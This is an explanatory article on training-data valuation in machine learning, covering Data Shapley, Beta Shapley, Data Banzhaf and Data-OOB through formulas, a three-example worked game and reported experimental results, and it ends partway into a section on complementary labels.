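# Beta Shapley, Data-OOB and OpenDataVal: Yongchan Kwon and James Zou on valuing training data

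## What does it mean to value a single training example?

Data valuation is an area of machine learning research that measures how much each training example helps or harms a model. A data valuation method assigns each example a number, called its data value, which is negative if the example makes the model worse on average. Most of the work concerns supervised learning, where an algorithm takes inputs paired with labels, such as photographs and the names of the animals in them, and produces a model that predicts the labels of new inputs. Training examples differ considerably in value because some have wrong labels, some repeat what hundreds of others already supply, and a few cover cases that no others do.

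Yongchan Kwon and James Zou proposed two such methods, Beta Shapley in 2022 and Data-OOB in 2023. With Kevin Jiang and Weixin Liang, they also built OpenDataVal, a benchmark for comparing these methods. Kwon and Zou both worked in Stanford University's Department of Biomedical Data Science when they published *Beta Shapley*. By 2026, Kwon had moved to Together AI, and Zou listed both Together AI and Stanford as affiliations (*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*).

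The simplest use of data values is to find wrong labels. In their conference slides for *Beta Shapley*, Kwon and Zou cite an estimate by Northcutt and colleagues that at least 6% of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is mislabelled. Checking the lowest-valued examples first should find such mistakes sooner than checking at random. Values can also help people choose which examples to train on, or indicate what kind of new example is worth collecting. They might also be used to set payments for the people who supply the data. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, began studying the subject while building a data market with a large American hospital. Patients would submit parts of their medical records, analysts would pay to train models on them, and the researchers needed a rule for dividing the payment among the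 patients.

### Utility, marginal contribution and leave-one-out

The utility of a set of examples S, written U(S), is the score of a model trained only on S. The score is usually the model's accuracy on examples held out from training, often called the validation set.

The value of a training example therefore depends on the learning algorithm, the score and the rest of the training data, as well as on the example itself (Ghorbani and Zou, *Data Shapley*, 2019). For example, a patient's record may be more valuable for training a logistic regression than a neural network, and its value may change if the task changes from predicting whether someone will develop heart disease to predicting at what age. Ghorbani and Zou regard this dependence as reasonable. More surprisingly, values can also change when only the validation data changes. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and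 Liu (2026) kept the training data and the model fixed, added random noise to the validation inputs, and found that the values of the training examples shrank towards zero.

With a utility in hand, one can measure what an example adds. Take an example i and some subset S of the other examples, train one model on S and another on S together with i, and subtract the first utility from the second. The result varies with S. A photograph of a heron may add a lot to a set without any herons and almost nothing to a set with five hundred. The marginal contribution of i at size k is the average of this difference over all subsets of exactly k other examples:

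m(i, k) = average of U(S with i) − U(S), over every subset S of k other examples.

In a training set of n examples, k runs from 0, where i joins an empty set, to n − 1, where i joins all the others.

The oldest method, leave-one-out (LOO), uses only the last of these. It measures the change in utility when one example is removed from the full training set, which is m(i, n − 1). LOO takes little compute compared with other data valuation methods, since n examples require only n + 1 trained models. Its weakness is that one example is least likely to make a difference when the rest of the training set is present. If two examples are near-copies, removing either one barely affects the model, so both receive a value of about zero, however useful their shared content is.

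### Data Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou's remedy was to use every subset size. They borrowed it from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had asked in 1953 how a group of players should divide a reward that they earned together, given what each smaller group could have earned by itself. In the machine-learning version the training examples are the players and the utility is the reward. The Data Shapley value of example i is the plain average of its marginal contributions:

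Data Shapley(i) = [m(i, 0) + m(i, 1) + … + m(i, n − 1)] / n.

Jia and colleagues, who worked on the same idea in parallel, give a description that is easier to picture. The examples arrive one at a time in a random order, and each gets credit for the change in utility when it arrives. An example's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. The two descriptions agree because an example is equally likely to arrive in any position, so each possible number of predecessors has the same weight of 1/n, and for a given number of predecessors, every subset of that size is equally likely.

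The case for this average over any other rests on four axioms, which Kwon and Zou list as linearity, null player, symmetry and efficiency. Linearity means that values add when scores add, so if the total score is the sum of the scores on two groups of test cases, an example's value for the total is the sum of its values for the two groups. The null player axiom gives a value of zero to an example that never changes the utility of any subset. In Kwon and Zou's slightly more general version, an example that always adds the same amount has that amount as its value. Symmetry requires two examples to have equal values if they would add equal amounts to any given subset. Efficiency requires all the data values to add up to the utility of the full training set, if the empty set has a utility of zero, as Jia and colleagues assume. Kwon and Zou instead give the empty set the score of the best constant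 guess, so the values add up to the improvement over that guess.

Shapley proved that only one formula satisfies all four axioms. The 2019 preprint lists just the first three and concludes that they already fix the value up to a constant factor. This is wrong, because leave-one-out also satisfies those three. It gives zero value to an example that never changes anything and equal values to interchangeable examples, and if two scores are added, their values add too. Kwon and Zou's 2022 paper correctly states that without the fourth axiom, efficiency, a whole family of weighted averages remains, called semivalues, which includes leave-one-out. Leave-one-out can therefore be criticized for failing to divide up the whole utility and for how it treats copies, but not for being unfair in the sense of the first three axioms.

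### A game with three examples

A small case from *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), co-authored by Kwon and Zou, shows both. The original case has three clients who each hold some data, but it works equally well with three training examples. The validation set has three equal parts, A, B and C. Examples 1 and 2 are identical, and either one is enough for a model to get A and B right. Example 3 covers C. Utility is the share of the validation set that the chosen examples cover.

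Examples 1 and 2 each have a utility of 2/3 alone. Together they still have 2/3, because the second copy adds nothing. Example 3 alone has a utility of 1/3. Either copy together with example 3 covers everything, as do all three examples, so the utility in both cases is 1.

Adding example 1 to the empty set raises utility from 0 to 2/3. Adding it to its copy, example 2, raises utility by 0, and adding it to example 3 raises utility from 1/3 to 1, a gain of 2/3. Its average contribution to subsets of size one is therefore 1/3. It adds nothing to the set of both other examples, because they already cover everything. The figures for example 2 are the same. Example 3 adds 1/3 in every case, because no other example covers C.

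| | Added to 0 others | Added to 1 other | Added to 2 others | Data Shapley | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 (A and B) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Example 2 (A and B) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Example 3 (C) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

When examples are added in random order, whichever copy comes first is credited with the full 2/3 and the later one with nothing. Each copy comes first in half of the orders, so each averages 1/3. The three Data Shapley values add up to 1, the utility of the full set, while the leave-one-out values add up to only 1/3, leaving two thirds of the utility not credited to any example.

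Whether that makes leave-one-out wrong depends on the decision. It is accurate for someone who wants to delete a single example, because either copy can be removed without loss. Someone relying on the Data Shapley value of 1/3 would expect a loss that does not occur. But someone who took the two zeros as permission to delete both copies would see utility fall from 1 to 1/3. The zeros look even worse as a basis for payment, since two people who supplied the only data on A and B would receive nothing because their examples were duplicates.

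Real training sets seldom contain such neat duplicates, but the two methods differ on real data too. Ghorbani and Zou put wrong labels into three small data sets (3,000 emails, 1,000 pictures of flowers and 1,000 pictures of clothes) and inspected the examples from lowest value to highest. In all three, they found the wrong labels with fewer inspections using Data Shapley than using leave-one-out. Leave-one-out did reasonably well with logistic regression on the flowers, but with the other two models it was about as good as inspecting at random. Kwon and Zou later compared the methods on fifteen data sets, using logistic regression and flipping 10% of the labels at random. They scored detection by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged examples that really are mislabelled) and recall (the share of mislabelled examples that the method flags), where 1 is perfect. Data Shapley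 averaged 0.411, which is far from perfect but more than twice leave-one-out's 0.178, though randomly flipped labels are a fairly artificial kind of error.

Ghorbani and Zou also used the values to choose training data. With records from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, they valued the data of 1,000 patients for predicting breast cancer and skin cancer, then trained a second model to estimate the value of other patients' data from their features. Adding new patients in order of estimated value improved the cancer predictions faster than adding them at random. In another experiment, they trained on 1,155 pictures of skin lesions from a Google image search and measured utility on pictures that specialists had taken and labelled. Dropping the training pictures with negative values and giving more weight to those with high values raised accuracy on other specialist pictures from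 29.6% to 37.8%.

### The cost of exact values, and the question of weights

Kwon and Zou took up two difficulties with Data Shapley, the first of which is computation. The formula uses the utility of every subset of the training data, and calculating each utility normally requires training a model. Three examples have only eight subsets, but a thousand have 2 to the power of 1,000, a number with 302 digits. *Local Shapley* (Yang and Chen, 2026) describes exact computation as #P-hard, which places it among counting problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

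Practitioners therefore estimate these values. Ghorbani and Zou's main procedure puts the training examples in a random order, adds them one by one, retrains after each addition and records the change in utility. It repeats this with new orders and averages the changes for each example. To save time, it stops partway through an order once the utility is close to that of the full training set, and counts the contributions of the remaining examples as zero. This still takes a lot of computation. Jia and colleagues calculated that the number of utility evaluations grows as n² log n when sampling whole orders, and they devised a method based on testing random groups of examples for which it grows as n (log n)². For a thousand examples, ignoring constant factors, the first method needs about seven million evaluations and the second about 48,000.

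For nearest-neighbour models, which label a new case by the training examples most similar to it, KNN Shapley uses a closed formula to compute exact Shapley values without retraining. Yang and Chen extend this idea to other models whose predictions depend on only part of the training data, such as decision trees, and train only once on each subset that matters. Data-OOB, Kwon and Zou's second method, does not use subset utilities.

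The other difficulty would remain even with unlimited computing power. Data Shapley gives every subset size the same weight, and Kwon and Zou doubted that this is the best choice for machine learning. The equal weights come from the efficiency axiom, which requires the values to add up to the total. That makes sense when dividing a sum of money, but Ghorbani and Zou did not go as far as to propose paying people exactly their Data Shapley value. The total is also irrelevant to finding bad labels, since doubling every value would break the axiom but leave the ranking unchanged. Without the axiom, nothing in learning theory singles out equal weights, and there is some reason to doubt them, because adding one more example to an already large subset changes very little.

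The weight given to each subset size can change which examples rank highest. In the three-example game, if only additions to the empty set counted, the two copies would be worth 2/3 each and example 3 would rank last with 1/3. If only additions to both other examples counted, the copies would be worth nothing and example 3 would rank first. The copies rank above example 3 whenever subsets of size 0 get more weight than subsets of size 2, and below it whenever subsets of size 0 get less. Data Shapley weights the two sizes equally, which produces the three-way tie. Beta Shapley makes those weights adjustable.

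## How does Beta Shapley weigh an example's contributions, and does it help?

Beta Shapley uses the same marginal contributions as Data Shapley but drops the efficiency axiom, which lets the user choose how much weight each subset size gets. Ranking examples does not require that axiom, but this alone does not show that other weights produce a better ranking. Kwon and Zou use experiments and a theory of noise to argue that they do.

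### Semivalues and the Beta weights

Kwon and Zou start from a theorem in game theory that gives the general form of a semivalue:

value(i) = v(0) m(i, 0) + v(1) m(i, 1) + … + v(n − 1) m(i, n − 1),

where the weights v(0) to v(n − 1) add up to 1. Roughly, linearity and the null player axiom make the value a weighted average of what i adds to each particular subset, and symmetry then requires subsets of the same size to have the same weight. Data Shapley sets every v(k) to 1/n, while leave-one-out puts all the weight on v(n − 1).

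To choose among these weightings, Kwon and Zou use the Beta distribution, a family of probability distributions on the numbers from 0 to 1 with two positive parameters, α and β. The weight of subset size k is

v(k) = C(n − 1, k) · B(k + β, n − 1 − k + α) / B(α, β).

C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the other n − 1 examples, and B is the Beta function. For positive whole numbers a and b, B(a, b) = (a − 1)! (b − 1)! / (a + b − 1)!.

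The weight v(k) is the probability that exactly k other examples are in the subset when example i is added, if each joins with probability t and t is drawn from the Beta distribution. With Beta(1,1), t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, which gives Data Shapley. A large β moves t towards 1 and makes the method more like leave-one-out. A large α moves t towards 0, so small subsets count most. Under Beta(16,1), the version that Kwon and Zou favour, t averages about 6%. Calculating from the formula, in a large training set Beta(16,1) puts about 81% of its weight on subsets smaller than a tenth of the data, compared with 10% for Data Shapley.

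When β is 1, the weights are easy to work out by hand. The first is v(0) = α / (n − 1 + α), and each later one is v(k) = v(k − 1) · (n − k) / (n − k − 1 + α). For the three-example game with two identical examples, Beta(16,1) gives:

| | Added to 0 others | Added to 1 other | Added to 2 others | Beta(16,1) value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.889 | 0.105 | 0.007 | |
| Example 1 (A and B) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.627 |
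| Example 2 (A and B) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.627 |
| Example 3 (C) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.333 |

The values add up to 1.588, although the three examples together have a utility of only 1. Data Shapley tied all three examples, but these values rank the two copies above example 3, the distinct one. That order is right for someone who can keep only one example, since a copy alone covers two thirds of the validation set. But someone who keeps the top two gets both copies, which still cover only two thirds, when one copy and example 3 would cover everything.

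Beta Shapley needs about as much computation as Data Shapley, so Kwon and Zou estimate it by sampling. For each example, their procedure picks a subset size, with all sizes equally likely, and then a random subset of that size. It trains one model on the subset with the example and one without it, multiplies the change in utility by n · v(k), and adds the result to a running average. It stops when ten parallel runs agree closely for every example. This wastes a lot of computation under Beta(16,1), because in a large training set half of the sampled subsets contain more than half of the data, and subsets that large together carry less than 0.002% of the weight. The advantage is that the same trained models can be reused for any α and β, and OpenDataVal can store the marginal contributions so that several methods share them.

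### Why small subsets might be more informative

Kwon and Zou treat the training set as a random sample and ask how much a fixed example's marginal contribution would vary from one sample to the next. The signal is the average contribution, which usually shrinks as the subset grows. The noise is the standard deviation around that average. Their theorem states that for large n the variance of the contribution at size k is close to

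(k + 1)² ζ / n,

where ζ measures how much the expected contribution depends on any single member of the subset.

The square reflects overlap between subsets. A marginal contribution is an average over many subsets, and averaging cancels noise only as far as the subsets differ. Two random subsets of k examples out of n share about k²/n members, so large subsets mostly contain the same examples. At size n − 1, only one subset excludes the example being valued, so averaging can't reduce the noise at all.

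The theorem holds only for subset sizes that grow more slowly than the square root of n. For 10,000 examples the square root is 100, so nearly all the sizes to which Beta(16,1) gives less weight are well beyond what the theorem covers. The theorem also assumes that a certain ratio of variances stays bounded, which Kwon and Zou checked in simulations but did not prove. Finally, ζ depends on k. If ζ falls fast enough as contributions shrink, the noise falls too, so the formula alone does not guarantee that the signal-to-noise ratio gets worse.

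For larger subsets, the evidence is therefore empirical. In simulated data with 500 training examples, the signal-to-noise ratio generally fell as subsets grew, for both regression and classification. Kwon and Zou then flipped a tenth of the labels in sets of 200 examples and compared the contributions of mislabeled and correctly labeled examples. The two groups' contributions differed clearly in small subsets, but their confidence bands overlapped in all four data sets plotted once subsets exceeded about 150 examples. At those sizes, a contribution is therefore little help in telling whether a label is wrong.

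### The experiments on fifteen data sets

Kwon and Zou ran their comparison on fifteen two-class data sets, one synthetic and the rest real, with 200 examples for training and 200 for validation in each. They flipped labels in both the training and validation sets and repeated everything 50 times. To find the bad labels without knowing how many there were, they split the values into two clusters and flagged every example whose value was below the lower cluster's average. In a second test, they trained on 50 of the 200 training examples, choosing those with higher values more often and never those with negative values.

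| Method | Mean F1 for flipped labels | Mean accuracy, training on 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(16,1) | 0.458 | 0.757 |
| Beta(4,1) | 0.451 | 0.757 |
| Contribution to one other example only | 0.442 | 0.750 |
| Data Shapley | 0.411 | 0.749 |
| KNN Shapley | 0.409 | 0.735 |
| Beta(1,4) | 0.259 | 0.612 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.178 | 0.564 |
| Random choice | – | 0.722 |

Beta(16,1) had a higher F1 than Data Shapley on thirteen of the fifteen data sets, but nearly half of its average lead comes from two of them, Fraud and Apsfail. In the training test, it led Data Shapley by less than one percentage point. The damage from weighting large subsets is much bigger than the gain from weighting small ones. Examples chosen with Beta(1,4) or leave-one-out gave a worse model than randomly chosen examples. Even contributions to a single other example, about the crudest measure possible, found flipped labels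 better than Data Shapley.

Real labelling mistakes were harder to find. Kwon and Zou tested the methods on the ten most easily confused pairs of classes in the test images of CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled photographs. Northcutt and colleagues had estimated that 5.85% of CIFAR-100's test labels were wrong. Beta(16,1) did best among the data valuation methods, but its F1 was only 0.225. On three pairs of tree species with many errors, its F1 was 0.307, compared with 0.273 for Northcutt and colleagues' method, which uses a model's uncertainty to find wrong labels.

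In two further tests, the best weighting depended on whether examples were being added or removed. When Kwon and Zou started from ten random examples and added others, highest-valued first, accuracy rose fastest with Beta(16,1). When they started from the full training set and removed the lowest-valued examples first, Data Shapley did slightly better than the others. They explain that the effect of removing examples from a full training set depends on what those examples add to large subsets, to which Beta(16,1) gives almost no weight.

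### Noise from training, and Data Banzhaf

Logistic regression produces the same model every time it trains on the same data, but neural networks usually don't, because their training starts from random settings and takes the examples in random order. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, computed data values for CIFAR-10 images five times, changing only the random seed. The Data Shapley rankings from different runs had an average correlation of 0.038, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Data Banzhaf, which gives every subset the same weight, reached 0.856. It fixes the t described earlier at one half, so each of the other examples has a 50% chance of joining and most subsets contain about half of the data.

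Wang and Jia also proved a theorem in its favour. They consider pairs of examples in which one contributes more than the other by at least some fixed amount at every subset size. The safety margin of a method is the smallest total disturbance of the utilities that could reverse the order of such a pair. Data Banzhaf has the largest safety margin of all semivalues, and its lead over Data Shapley and leave-one-out grows exponentially with n. Applying the same definition to Beta Shapley gives the last column of this table, by direct calculation for a training set of ten examples:

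| Method | Weight on subsets below a tenth of the data (large n) | Safety margin, with leave-one-out as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(16,1) | 81% | 1.5 |
| Beta(4,1) | 34% | 2.9 |
| Data Shapley | 10% | 5.8 |
| Data Banzhaf | almost 0% | 16 |
| Leave-one-out | 0% | 1 |

By this measure, Beta(16,1) is barely safer than leave-one-out. The worst disturbance affects the subsets with the most weight, and Beta(16,1) concentrates its weight on the empty set and a few very small subsets. This does not contradict Kwon and Zou's argument, which is about a different kind of noise, caused by chance in which examples are in the training set.

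Randomness in training is not adversarial, though, so a worst-case theorem may be a poor guide to typical performance. Wang and Jia's own tests with neural networks on thirteen data sets gave mixed results. When they used the values to decide how often to train on each example, Data Banzhaf was best or tied for best on eleven. The differences were small. On the nine data sets where they ran every method, mean accuracy was 83.7% with Data Banzhaf, 82.8% with Data Shapley, 82.7% with Beta(16,1) and 82.2% with no weighting. For finding flipped labels, Data Banzhaf came first on six of the thirteen, more than any other method. But on the same nine data sets, Data Shapley had the highest mean F1, at 0.443, followed by Beta(4,1) at 0.424, Data Banzhaf at 0.389 and Beta(16,1) at 0.376. Beta(16,1) did not keep the advantage it had with logistic regression.

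Wang and Jia left Beta Shapley out on the other four data sets because it became numerically unstable with 1,000 examples or more. That looks like an implementation problem, since the step-by-step rule given above for the weights avoids very large numbers. Data Banzhaf has a more basic computational advantage. An example's value is the average utility of random subsets that contain it minus the average for those that do not, so the method can use every trained model to value every example.

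### Arbitrary choices about tiny subsets

A method that relies on small subsets also depends on how the analyst handles subsets with too little data to train the usual model. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, give the example of an ordinary regression with 100 input variables and 1,000 records. With fewer than 100 records, the regression has no unique solution. An analyst could switch to a variant that still works, or treat such subsets as worthless and give them the utility of the empty set. Both choices are reasonable, and neither affects the model trained on all 1,000 records.

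The treatment of small subsets affects the values. Diehl and Wilson varied the size below which a subset counted as untrained, up to a tenth of the data, on five data sets. Under Data Shapley, on a credit data set, this choice could change the median example's payout by about five times the average payout, and some payouts by up to fifteen times the average. Rankings under Data Shapley also moved considerably, while those under Data Banzhaf stayed fairly stable because it gives small subsets so little weight. A dishonest valuer could exploit this, because once the contributions at each size are known, it takes little extra work to find the treatment of small subsets that pays a favoured group the most.

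Diehl and Wilson tested Shapley and Banzhaf values, not Beta Shapley. But the subset sizes they varied carry a tenth of the weight in Data Shapley and about four fifths in Beta(16,1), so there is good reason to expect such changes to affect Beta(16,1) more.

Anyone who uses standard software makes such a choice, perhaps without noticing, because OpenDataVal ignores subsets with fewer than five examples by default. In a training set of 200, the size that Kwon and Zou used, those subsets carry 2.5% of the weight under Data Shapley and about 32% under Beta(16,1). With 1,000 examples, the shares are 0.5% and about 8%. OpenDataVal's default for Beta Shapley is Beta(4,1), which lowers the ignored share to about 10% at 200 examples.

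The choice of score also affects Beta(4,1)'s rankings. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*, ranked the examples of eight data sets twice, once with accuracy as the utility and once with the model's F1 score. For Beta(4,1), the correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.95 on a breast cancer data set to −0.44 on a credit data set, where examples ranked high under one score tended to rank low under the other. Data Shapley's results were very similar. Data Banzhaf's two rankings agreed more closely than Beta(4,1)'s on seven of the eight data sets and less closely on the other.

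### How an example's value changes with the size of the data

All semivalues combine contributions at different subset sizes into one number, which hides how they change with size. Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, a paper co-authored by Zou, measured that change for individual examples. They found that the average contribution to a set of k others is close to

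c / k^a,

where c and a differ from example to example, and a mostly lies between 1 and 1.5. The formula explained over 90% of the variation in average contributions for logistic regression, support vector machines and small neural networks, on three data sets.

Because the exponent a varies between examples, their rankings can reverse as the data grow. If one example contributes 1/k^1.5 and another 0.05/k, the first is worth twice as much as the second in a set of 100 and half as much in a set of 1,600. With logistic regression, contributions from examples near the boundary between two classes tended to shrink more slowly, perhaps because a model that already has the boundary roughly right learns only from examples near it.

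Covert and colleagues then chose 20 new examples to add to an existing training set. With 100 CIFAR-10 images in the set, choosing by the predicted contribution at size 100 raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points on average, against 2.1 for a version of Data Shapley and 2.0 for a random choice. With 1,000 images, the examples chosen for size 100 added 0.05 points, about the same as random ones, while those chosen for size 1,000 added 0.17 and the Shapley choice 0.18. This fits Kwon and Zou's addition and removal tests. Emphasis on small subsets suits someone building a small training set, while contributions to large subsets are more useful to someone extending a large one. Covert and colleagues caution that they predict an example's contribution to a random set of a given size, without accounting for what the existing set already contains.

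Lyu and Peng (2026), in *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression*, give an algorithm that can compute Beta Shapley exactly for models that predict from the K closest training examples and give closer ones more weight. Adding an example changes such a prediction only if it becomes one of the K closest, either by filling a free place or by replacing the farthest. The algorithm groups subsets by the total weight of their K closest members and adds up the utilities of each group at once, without training any models. Switching from Data Shapley to Beta Shapley changes only the coefficients for the subset sizes, and the running time stays the same. With K = 5 and weights rounded to eight levels, computing the Data Shapley values of 100,000 examples took 8.5 seconds for each validation case.

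Exact values avoid sampling error, which can be large. With ten validation cases and the same computing time, the rank correlation between sampled and exact Data Shapley values fell from 0.93 for 150 examples to 0.34 for 100,000. However, when Lyu and Peng used the values to find corrupted training examples, the sampled values did as well as the exact ones.

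## How does Data-OOB value examples from one trained ensemble?

Semivalues compare models trained with an example to models trained without it. Data-OOB (Kwon and Zou, 2023) uses only the models trained without the example and measures how often they predict its label. These models all belong to one ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined.

### Bagging and the out-of-bag estimate

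The ensemble comes from bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in *Bagging Predictors* (1996). Each model trains on its own bootstrap sample, made by drawing n times at random from the n training examples and putting each one back after drawing it. Some examples appear several times in a sample and others not at all. The ensemble predicts the class its models predict most often, or the average of their predictions if these are numerical. A random forest is a bagged ensemble of decision trees, with extra randomness in which features each tree uses.

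A single draw misses a given example with probability 1 − 1/n, and all n draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, which is about 37% unless n is very small. An example missed by all n draws is out-of-bag (OOB) for that model. As *Truncated Out-of-Bag Probability Gain* (2026) explains, a tree's predictions for its OOB examples behave like predictions on new data because the tree was not trained on them. Averaging the scores of these predictions over the whole training set gives the OOB estimate of accuracy, which *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation* (2025) says is popular because it needs no separate validation set.

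### The formula

Kwon and Zou take the out-of-bag estimate apart and keep each example's share:

Data-OOB(i) = [sum of T(y_i, f_b(x_i)) over the models b that left out i] / [number of models that left out i].

Here x_i is the example's input, y_i is its label, and f_b(x_i) is the prediction of model b. For classification, the score T is 1 if the prediction matches the label and 0 otherwise. For numerical outcomes, T is the negative squared error.

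In a forest of 800 trees, about 294 leave out any given example. If 30 of them predict its label, its value is 30/294, or 0.10. If 280 do, its value is 0.95. The average value across all examples is the out-of-bag estimate.

In classification these values can't be negative, so zero no longer separates helpful examples from harmful ones, and anyone cleaning data has to choose a cut-off or inspect examples starting with the lowest values. The values stabilize quickly as trees are added. Kwon and Zou's F1 scores for finding flipped labels differed by at most 0.007 across ensembles of 400, 800 and 3,200 trees.

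Data-OOB needs no validation set because it uses each training example to test the trees that were trained without it. It needs no further training because those trees already exist. For 100,000 examples with ten features, computing the values took 13% as long as training the forest. The method saves less computation for someone whose model is a single neural network, because they must either train a bagged ensemble of networks or accept values from a different kind of model.

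### What the jackknife result shows

Kwon and Zou also relate Data-OOB values to the infinitesimal jackknife, which measures how fast an estimate, here out-of-bag accuracy, changes when one example gets slightly more weight. They prove that if example i's influence on this accuracy exceeds example j's by more than 4√2 · s, then i has the higher Data-OOB value. The term s is the standard deviation, across trees, of the share of the training set that a tree both leaves out and predicts correctly.

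The theorem is correct, but its condition is hardly ever met. In the proof, the gap in influence has two parts. One is the difference between the two Data-OOB values times roughly 2/n, which is at most about 2/n. The other reflects how often each tree drew the two examples, and is at most about 3.84 · s. The required gap is about 5.66 · s, so the two parts can add up to it only if s is below roughly 1.1/n. With a thousand examples, that limit is 0.0011. But the number of examples a tree leaves out then has a standard deviation of about ten, which alone makes s about 0.008 for trees that are 80% accurate. Larger data sets don't help, because the limit shrinks like 1/n and s only like 1/√n.

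The result therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the two rankings agree on real data. It also includes no comparison of Data-OOB with Data Shapley or with any change in held-out accuracy, so the case for the method has to come from experiments.

### The experiments on twelve data sets

Data-OOB's clearest advantage is its running time. On synthetic data with a million examples and 100 features, it took less than 2.25 hours on one processor, including the time to train the forest. With 100,000 examples and ten features, it was 54 times faster than KNN Shapley, even though KNN Shapley has a closed formula. KNN Shapley sorts all n training examples once for every validation example, so its running time grows as n² log n if the validation set grows in proportion to the training set. Data-OOB's running time grows as n log n when the number of trees and features is fixed.

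To test how well each method detects wrong labels, Kwon and Zou flipped 10% of the labels in twelve classification data sets. Much as in their Beta Shapley tests, they split the values into two clusters and flagged the points in the lower one. They used decision trees for Data Shapley and Beta Shapley too, and gave every method except Data-OOB a validation set a tenth the size of the training set. The table shows F1 scores for seven of the data sets and the mean of all twelve.

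| Data set | KNN Shapley, n = 1,000 | Data Shapley, n = 1,000 | Beta Shapley, n = 1,000 | Data-OOB, n = 1,000 | Data-OOB, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pol | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| MiniBooNE | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| jannis | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| nomao | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| creditcard | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| webdata_wXa | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
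| covertype | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Mean of all twelve | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

With 1,000 examples, Data-OOB came first on eight data sets. It lost narrowly on nomao, creditcard and webdata_wXa, and by more on covertype. The pol data set alone accounts for about two fifths of its average lead over Beta Shapley. With 10,000 examples, Kwon and Zou left out Data Shapley and Beta Shapley because they were too slow, and Data-OOB lost only on covertype, where KNN Shapley scored 0.66. The validation sets may have lowered the other methods' scores. With only 100 validation examples, accuracy changes in steps of one percentage point, which is coarse for measuring what one example adds.

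In the removal test, Kwon and Zou deleted examples in order from lowest to highest value, retraining a logistic regression along the way. On jannis with 10,000 examples, accuracy was 72.2% after they deleted 80% of the data, 0.3 points lower than with the full set. On pol, accuracy rose from 87.9% to 90.9%. The full sets contained the flipped labels, and Kwon and Zou suggest that the early gains came from deleting those. appliedAI, whose TransferLab publishes a software library for data valuation, called the results impressive but judged the removal comparison less clear-cut on eight of the twelve data sets.

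### Rare but correct examples

A low Data-OOB value means that the rest of the data does not predict the example's label. This can happen because the label is wrong or because the example is the only one of its kind. If a training set contains only one heron, correctly labelled, the trees trained without it have no herons to learn from and will probably misclassify it, giving it a value near zero.

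The three-example game shows how far an example's Data-OOB value can be from its usefulness. Only example 3 covers part C of the validation set, so models trained without it get C wrong and its Data-OOB value is 0, although deleting it would reduce the utility by a third. Examples 1 and 2 are copies. When a bootstrap sample leaves out one of them, each of its three draws is equally likely to pick the other copy or example 3, so the sample lacks both copies only one time in eight. Each copy therefore has an expected value of 7/8, although deleting either one would not change the utility. Leave-one-out ranks the three examples in the opposite order.

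Feldman and Zhang (2020) studied such examples in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. Their memorization score is the share of models that get an example right after training on it, minus the share that get it right without having trained on it. The second share is in effect a Data-OOB value, except that each model trains on a random 70% of the data instead of a bootstrap sample. Neural networks usually fit whatever they train on, so a high memorization score corresponds to a low Data-OOB value. Feldman and Zhang found that the high-scoring examples were a mixture of unusual examples and mislabelled ones. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples scored 0.3 or more, and removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size, so as a group they were more useful than average even with the mislabelled examples included.

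Whether to keep such examples seems to depend on how much data will remain. In *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026), Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber pruned six data sets of 1,000 training examples each. Keeping the 30% with the highest Data-OOB values gave lower accuracy than keeping a random 30% on four of the six, including the census data set adult (71.5% against 73.4%). When only 5% were kept, Data-OOB beat random choice on five, including film reviews (78.0% against 67.5%). This fits the theory in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), which recommends keeping hard examples when data are abundant and easy ones when they are scarce, since a model trained on very few examples has to learn the common cases first.

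### Duplicates

Kwon and Zou acknowledge that Data-OOB can give harmful examples high values if the data contain many duplicates. Even one extra copy matters. Suppose a mislabeled example appears twice. A tree that leaves out the first copy made all n of its draws from the other n − 1 examples, so the chance that it also missed the second copy is (1 − 1/(n − 1))^n, again about 37%. The other 63% of the time, it trained on the same input with the same wrong label. A fully grown tree generally reproduces its training labels, so it will predict that wrong label for the first copy.

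If the example would have had a value of 0.10 without its copy, each copy gets about 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.10 = 0.67. With three copies, each gets about 0.88. The mistake moves from the bottom of the ranking into the range of ordinary correct examples.

Kwon and Zou suggest removing duplicates first and call for a more principled solution. Exact copies are easy to delete, but near-copies, such as successive frames of a video or several records from one patient, can cause the same problem and are harder to define.

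### When the errors are the predictable part

Wrong labels can also be predictable without any copying. *CAVA* (Mai, Lin and Nguyen, 2026) tested Data-OOB on complementary labels, which name a class that an example does *not* belong to. It can be quicker to say that a photograph does not show a truck than to say what it shows. The harmful mistake is to name the true class, such as labelling a ship "not a ship".

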